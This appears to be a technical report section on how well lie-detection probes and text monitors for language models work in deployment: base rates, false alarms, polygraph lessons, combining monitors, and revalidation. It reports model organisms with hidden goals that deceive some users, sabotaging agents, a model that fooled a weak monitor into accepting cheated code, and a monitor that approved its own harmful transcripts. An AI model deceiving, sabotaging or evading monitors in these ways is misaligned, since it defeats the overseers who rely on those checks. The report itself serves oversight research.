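A model that lies in some settings can also be honest during the test. The Bird Labs organism recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers about computing hardware when its system prompt identified an enterprise customer, and in none when it identified a free user. With free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, which the researchers consider correct because the goal is inactive there. An auditor who tested the model only with free-user prompts would get honest denials and low probe scores, even though the model misleads enterprise customers.

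Medical researchers reduce spectrum bias by testing everyone who comes to a clinic with the relevant symptoms, including the doubtful cases. A probe's developer could similarly draw a random sample of the model's real conversations and have people label them without seeing the probe's scores. This would show how the probe scores fiction, half-truths and honest denials, and the conversations would contain fewer cues that the model was being tested. It would reveal much less about the lies the probe misses, because reviewers would find few lies and might not recognize the most skillful ones.

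## Usefulness: base rates, false alarms and what a probe adds to other monitors

A probe that detects lies in ordinary use may still be of little help to the people who run it. It is useful if overseers prevent more harm with it than without it, after allowing for the time they lose to false alarms. This usefulness, which medicine calls clinical utility, depends on how often the model lies, what happens after an alarm, and which other monitors the overseers already have.

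### How many alarms are real

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an alarm is the share of flagged responses that really are lies. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate π, the share of all responses that are lies. Among *N* responses, the monitor correctly flags *N* × π × TPR lies and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − π) × FPR honest responses, so

PPV = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

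Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are lies. A monitor that catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses would catch 95 lies and raise 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, would be real. If checking an alarm takes five minutes, reviewers would spend about nine hours for every lie they find.

The same monitor looks very different on a test set in which half of the responses are lies.

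| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Nobody knows the base rate of lies for a deployed model, so an operator should calculate the predictive value for a range of plausible rates. *HALLMARK* (2026) does this for language models that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

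It is often easier to work with odds:

odds of a lie after an alarm = odds before × TPR / FPR

The last factor, called the likelihood ratio, is 95 here, which raises the odds of a lie from 1:9,999 to about 1:105. An alarm is strong evidence of a lie, but the starting odds are so low that the response is still probably honest.

### Stricter thresholds and second reviews

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the probe will then miss more lies. The second and third rows of this table assume that the scores of lies and honest responses follow bell curves of equal width. The last two rows add a reviewer who catches 90% of the lies that the probe flags and normally passes 95% of honest responses.

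| Arrangement | Lies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a 1% false positive rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe with a 0.1% false positive rate | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Probe with a 0.01% false positive rate | 60 | 100 | 37% |
| Probe at 1%, then an independent reviewer | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| Probe at 1%, then a reviewer who shares half of its false alarms | 86 | 5,250 | 1.6% |

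In the fourth row, the reviewer's likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, and the two ratios multiply to 1,710. *Agentic Security* (2026), which analyzes similar two-stage checks in automated security testing, points out that this multiplication is valid only if the stages make independent errors. If the second stage repeats the first stage's mistakes, it adds no information.

The last row shows that the benefit can quickly disappear when the probe and the reviewer make the same mistake. Suppose half of the probe's false alarms come from fiction, and the reviewer is a language model that also mistakes fiction for lying. The reviewer then upholds all 5,000 of those alarms, along with 5% of the rest. Similarly, three alarms in one short story are not three separate pieces of evidence, because the fiction could have caused all of them.

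*Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as in the kind of evidence it uses. If a probe flags an agent's report, a reviewer could compare the report with the log of what the agent's tools did. A second probe on the same activations would be a poor choice because it may respond to the same features of the prompt.

### The polygraph

The US government met the same problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee reviewed the evidence for using it to screen employees with access to secrets. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of polygraph tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that such tests distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though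 well below perfection", but expected polygraphs to be less accurate in screening, where the questions are vaguer and nobody knows what the examinee may have done.

To illustrate the consequences, the committee imagined screening 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a test that had an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90. The committee thought this was better than the polygraph could achieve.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
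|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would classify 99.9% correctly.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees, and that agencies, if they used it at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. In 2001, before the review was published, Congress had directed the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph program and take the committee's findings into account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009), the options still under discussion six years after the review ranged from expanding the screening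 to ending it.

Medicine sometimes screens for rare diseases with tests that raise many false alarms. The committee explains that this works because doctors can follow a positive result with a more accurate test, whereas no such test is available after a positive polygraph result. Some probe alarms are easier to follow up than others. A reviewer can often check a model's report on a coding task against files and logs, but has no comparable way to check a model's denial that it has a hidden goal.

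The National Research Council also warned that too much confidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. A probe could do similar harm. If a company has staff read fewer transcripts because its probe has raised few alarms, and the probe misses lies that the staff would have caught, the company would have been better off without the probe.

### How well monitors do by reading the text

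Before adding a probe, an operator would probably already have a language model reading the conversations. Researchers call this a black-box monitor because it doesn't use the monitored model's activations, unlike a white-box monitor such as a probe.

EleutherAI entered both kinds of method in Aletheia's Quest, the lie-detection competition of July 2026, and found black-box methods much stronger than it had expected. Its judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model that examined transcripts from models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the tested model's reply. It then rewrote that reply as a plain list of factual claims and decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive. It made this decision twice, with the options in opposite orders, to cancel any bias toward the option listed first.

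This method had an average AUROC of 0.926 across six combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.758 for the organizers' judge and at most 0.644 for their probes. EleutherAI's white-box entry, which reached 0.945, combined the same judge with the suspect model's own verdict on the conversation and a linear probe. The probe counted only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. The average gain was 0.019, and EleutherAI's results do not show how much of it came from the probe. For Nemotron on the Notus dataset, the white-box entry did worse than the judge alone, at 0.905 compared with 0.923.

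The judge may have done so well because most of the lies concerned well-known facts. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma said it didn't know. The reply was false for the first group and true for the second. Although the wording was identical, three judge models distinguished the false replies from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

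The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to guess Gemma's. A judge's own ability to answer a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions that the judges were equally able to answer, their verdicts were no better than chance. This method should work on facts that most models know but fail on a secret that only one model has learned.

A judge can also read the model's written reasoning. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, such a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on lies learned in training, compared with 0.65 for the better of their activation probes. But the team had selected those lies based on the model's reasoning, so the result does not show how well the judge would detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal. The comparison is also uneven because the team chose the judge's threshold by hand and set the probes' thresholds on unrelated chat.

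### The case for white-box methods

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the deception team at FAR.AI, a research organization, argues that black-box monitoring has structural flaws. A monitor powerful enough to supervise an advanced model may not be trustworthy. The team built a model that judged dangerous responses accurately but always approved transcripts in which it had itself helped with bioweapons. A weaker monitor may be trustworthy but easy to fool. Another of the team's models cheated on a programming problem and persuaded a small monitor to accept the solution. And if a model always denies having a secret goal, its text may contain no evidence of that goal.

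A linear probe avoids the first two problems because it has no goals and doesn't follow arguments. FAR.AI's team concedes that probes may generalize less well than language models, which start with broad knowledge of the world, and the failures on new datasets support this. EleutherAI's result is some evidence against the worry about weak monitors, because a 9-billion-parameter judge did well at detecting lies by much larger models. But those lies were mostly easy to check, and EleutherAI expects such methods to become less effective as models grow more capable.

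*Telling FIBS*, also from FAR.AI, tests the argument on agents that follow secret instructions to sabotage their work. On BashArena, a set of system administration tasks, one of its multi-layer probes had an AUROC of 0.980 on Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the agent's messages and actions, had an AUROC of 0.976. These scores are nearly the same, but the two monitors perform very differently when each may flag only 1% of honest steps.

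| Agent | Haiku 5.5, reading the text | The agent, reading its own text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35% | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 51% | No usable threshold | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 76% | 92% |

The figures are the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began. They favor probes, but the comparison has limits. The text monitors gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and some gave the maximum score to so many honest steps that no threshold could achieve a 1% false alarm rate. Nemotron did this when it monitored itself, so it has no figure there. Finer scores might close part of the gap. On another set of tasks, SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the best probe on Kimi K3, at 65%.

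None of the text monitors saw the agents' reasoning. The researchers withheld it because they expect future models' reasoning to become less informative. But a company that can read an agent's reasoning today needs to know what a probe adds to a monitor that reads it.

The 1% false-alarm rate also applies to each step. Qwen's honest BashArena runs averaged about 78 steps, so if false alarms were independent across steps, about 54% of honest runs would raise at least one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds on whole interactions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

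The argument about hidden knowledge has its best test in the denials of hidden goals, where the same words are a lie from one model and true from another. A simple alternative to a probe is to ask the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probabilities it gives to "No" and "Yes". This self-report needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. With each method flagging at most 2% of honest denials, the share of lies caught was:

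| Hidden behavior | Probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 42% | 7% |
| Favors itself in comparisons of AI assistants | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is female | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is male | 25% | 61% |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 94% | 89% |
| Median of all eight organisms | 40% | 39% |

Access to the model beyond its text clearly helps detect these lies, but the probe's median result is no better than that of asking the model. The probe could still prove more dependable, because a model might learn to answer the question as consistently as it denies the goal, though the experiment did not test this.

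### The gain from adding a probe

An operator can run a probe alongside a text monitor, so it is more useful to measure how many additional lies reviewers would find if the operator added the probe to the best existing monitor than to measure which of the two is better alone. The review budget should be the same with and without the probe.

Suppose reviewers can read 500 responses a day. They find 60 lies in the 500 that the text monitor scores highest, and 66 in the 500 with the highest combined score from the text monitor and the probe. Adding the probe catches six more lies a day, whether it would have found 20 or 50 by itself. If the reviewers instead read everything that either monitor flagged, they might find more lies simply because they had read more responses.

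By this standard, a mediocre probe can be valuable if it catches lies that other monitors miss. The table of hidden goals suggests this is possible, because the probe and the self-report do well on different models. *Telling FIBS* does not report how well they perform when combined, so the size of the gain is unknown.

The closest published measure is the black-to-white boost, which Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025). They gave one monitor only the text and another both the text and the probe's score for each token, then measured how much better the second did. They called the boosts from existing probes weak but encouraging. EleutherAI's gain of 0.019 is roughly a boost of this kind, although part of it came from the self-evaluation. An operator deciding whether to deploy a probe would also need to know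 the boost at a fixed number of reviews, since a small change in AUROC can correspond to a large change in the number of lies caught.

A probe can also be useful because it is cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide. A cheaper version still had a lower error rate than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The operator could spend the savings on a better text monitor or more reviewers.

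If a probe screens out responses that it scores as clearly honest, and a language model checks only the rest, the combined system misses any lies among the screened-out responses. If the probe screens out 30% of lies, the system can catch at most 70%, even if the language model would have caught them all. An operator can limit this risk by also sending the language model a random sample of the screened-out responses.

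### Changes that require new validation

Validation applies to a particular model in a particular setting, and operators change both. How much work they must repeat depends on the change.

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| New model weights, including fine-tuning | Refit the probe if necessary and repeat the full validation |
| New serving software, number format or chat format | Rerun stored responses, and repeat the accuracy tests if their scores move |
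| New system prompt, language or kind of task | Measure the false positive rate on honest responses from the new setting, and the true positive rate on confirmed lies from it |
| New base rate | Recalculate the predictive value and check whether the kinds of lies have changed too |
| Better text monitor | Measure again what the probe adds |

When a model's weights change, a probe refitted by the same recipe may not perform similarly. *Telling FIBS* set thresholds to flag 5% of honest responses from its own dataset, then tested the probes on multiple-choice answers that a hint might have influenced. On the two smallest models, the multi-layer probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. One of those probe designs flagged at most 7% on the larger models.

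Software changes that affect a probe's performance can be easy to overlook. When the researchers kept an agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation instead of deleting it, the AUROC on Nemotron-3 Nano fell by 0.13 to 0.17, which left some probes at chance. On the much larger Nemotron-3 Ultra, it changed by less than 0.02. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live traffic, notes that incompatible software can produce wrong activations without any warning, and its design requires such faults to cause an error.

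A new system prompt or language can change both the model's behavior and the probe's accuracy. A single line in the system prompt determines whether the Bird Labs organism has a hidden goal. Haller's team found that translation sharply reduced the accuracy of truth probes. Conversation length matters too. Kramár's team found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

A higher or lower base rate does not by itself change the true or false positive rate. If the number of lies in the earlier example rose from 100 to 1,000 per million, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 0.9% to 8.7% with the same probe. In practice, lies may become more common because users have found a new way to provoke them, and the probe may not have been tested on lies of that kind.

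### Tracking drift when labels are scarce

Some changes are unplanned, such as when users bring new topics or write longer prompts. The share of responses that raise an alarm is the easiest thing to track. When lies are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so a rise in this share usually means the false positive rate has risen.

An operator can learn almost nothing about missed lies from the alarm rate. If the probe in the example of a million responses stopped detecting lies altogether, the number of alarms would fall from 10,094 to 9,999. The operator would probably not notice this drop of 95, because chance alone would make the total vary by about 100 between batches of a million responses. Comparing the full distribution of scores with last month's has the same weakness.

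Reviewers can estimate the predictive value directly by checking a random sample of alarms. Random checks of unflagged responses would rarely find a missed lie. Only five lies remain among about 990,000 unflagged responses, so someone who read 1,000 of those responses would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing one. Reviewers would do better to check responses just below the threshold and those that another monitor flagged.

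When two monitors run side by side, the overlap between the lies they catch gives a rough estimate of how many both miss. Suppose reviewers confirm 60 lies from the probe's alarms and 50 from a text monitor's, with 40 in both groups. If the monitors catch lies independently, the total is about 60 × 50/40 = 75. The reviewers have found 70 different lies, so both monitors missed about five. If both tend to miss the same subtle lies, this estimate is too low.

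An operator can measure the true positive rate by regularly inserting known lies into the stream, as medical laboratories run control samples through their machines. With 100 inserted lies, a fall in that rate from 95% to 80% would be easy to see. The inserted lies have to come from the current model and resemble the ones the operator fears, and such realistic examples are hard to find. Monitors that read text face the same problem. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that without more targeted tests, it cannot yet confidently measure how much misbehavior its monitoring misses in open-ended real traffic.
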